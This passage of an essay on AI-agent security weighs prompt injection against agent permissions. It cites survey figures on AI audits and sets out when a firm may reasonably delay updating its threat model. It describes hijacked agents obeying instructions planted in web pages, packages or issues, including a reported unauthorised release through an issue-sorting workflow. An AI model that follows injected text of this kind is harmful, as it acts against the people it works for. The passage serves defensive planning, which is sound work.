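LeadDev's *Shai-Hulud shows engineering teams have a new AI security problem* argues that the permissions teams give agents are a different problem from prompt injection. The two are better treated together, since a hijacked agent tries to follow the injected instructions but can do only what its permissions allow. Still, the distinction is useful for judging firms, because a company that has no model of prompt injection but gives its agents very little access may be safer than one with a detailed model and careless permissions.

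### What customers, auditors and insurers ask

Outside pressure could make firms update their models even if nobody inside has the time or authority. Customers have started to ask about AI, and Bromiley reports that 69 per cent of organisations carry out AI-specific assessments of third parties, up from 57 per cent in 2025. However, 47 per cent trust vendors to manage their own AI risk without an audit, up from 27 per cent. Some organisations do both, and Bromiley concludes that their assessments must be little more than form-filling.

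Auditors lack an agreed list of questions. Fifty-four per cent of practitioners said there were no established frameworks for AI audits, almost the same share as the year before. Only 24 per cent gave regulation as the main reason for governing AI, while 43 per cent cited internal risk management. Bromiley points out that companies can easily postpone internal projects when other work becomes urgent.

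None of these figures measures how many customers or auditors ask what a coding agent can reach, and there seems to be no public figure for insurers. A clinic that buys from Marlow would learn much more by asking whether any agent that reads outsiders' text can publish code or open patient records than by asking whether the firm uses AI.

### When waiting is reasonable

Some firms may have had a good reason not to update their threat models. Hidden attacks were rare in the GitHub items that Nakibly and Babo searched, and every model that Dziemian and colleagues tested resisted more than 90 per cent of attempts. Criminals also send convincing emails and look for unpatched servers every day, and work on agents takes time away from defending against those threats.

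Waiting has benefits too. Vendors keep improving their AI models and default settings, so a firm that waits gets some protection without doing any work. A detailed risk model of today's harness may be wrong within months, and one built later can draw on better data about attacks.

A rough calculation supports this view for some businesses. A firm with ten developers, no public repository and no connector that fetches crash reports would face only one of the four paths that Marlow priced, web pages. That path cost Marlow about $1,400 a year with 60 developers, so it would cost this firm about $230. If a full revision took $5,000 of staff time and removed the risk completely, the attack rate would still have to be more than 20 times higher for the work to pay for itself within a year. The estimate leaves out hostile text in packages, for which there is no good attack rate, and most of its other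 inputs are guesses, but the gap is wide enough that the firm could sensibly put other work first.

The argument holds only if the firm is an average target with limited losses. It fails for a company whose agent any stranger can start, because attackers can find that agent and practise on a copy. It also fails where one successful attack could reach many customers. Cline's unauthorised release appeared 58 days after the company added its issue-sorting workflow, so a yearly review would have been too slow.

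Delay is therefore reasonable for a firm that meets all of these conditions:

- Outsiders cannot start its agents or send them text automatically.
- Its agents cannot publish software or reach customers' data or live systems.
- It could afford the worst outcome, or undo it.

A small company that uses agents to build internal tools or a team trying them out on machines with no real credentials might qualify. Marlow does not, and neither does a popular open-source project with an automated issue sorter or a bank whose developers run agents while logged in to live systems.

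Many businesses probably fall in between, with private repositories but agents that share a developer's cloud login. They can postpone the full analysis if they first take quick steps to meet the conditions, such as listing their agents, removing logins the agents don't need and turning on the sandbox. None of these steps requires estimating how often attacks occur.

A firm that decides to wait should write down its reasons and what event would end the delay, such as making a repository public. Doing so updates its threat model, even if its controls stay the same. Most surveys would not distinguish this firm from one that had never considered the question, so the share of firms without special controls for agents overstates the share that have made a mistake.
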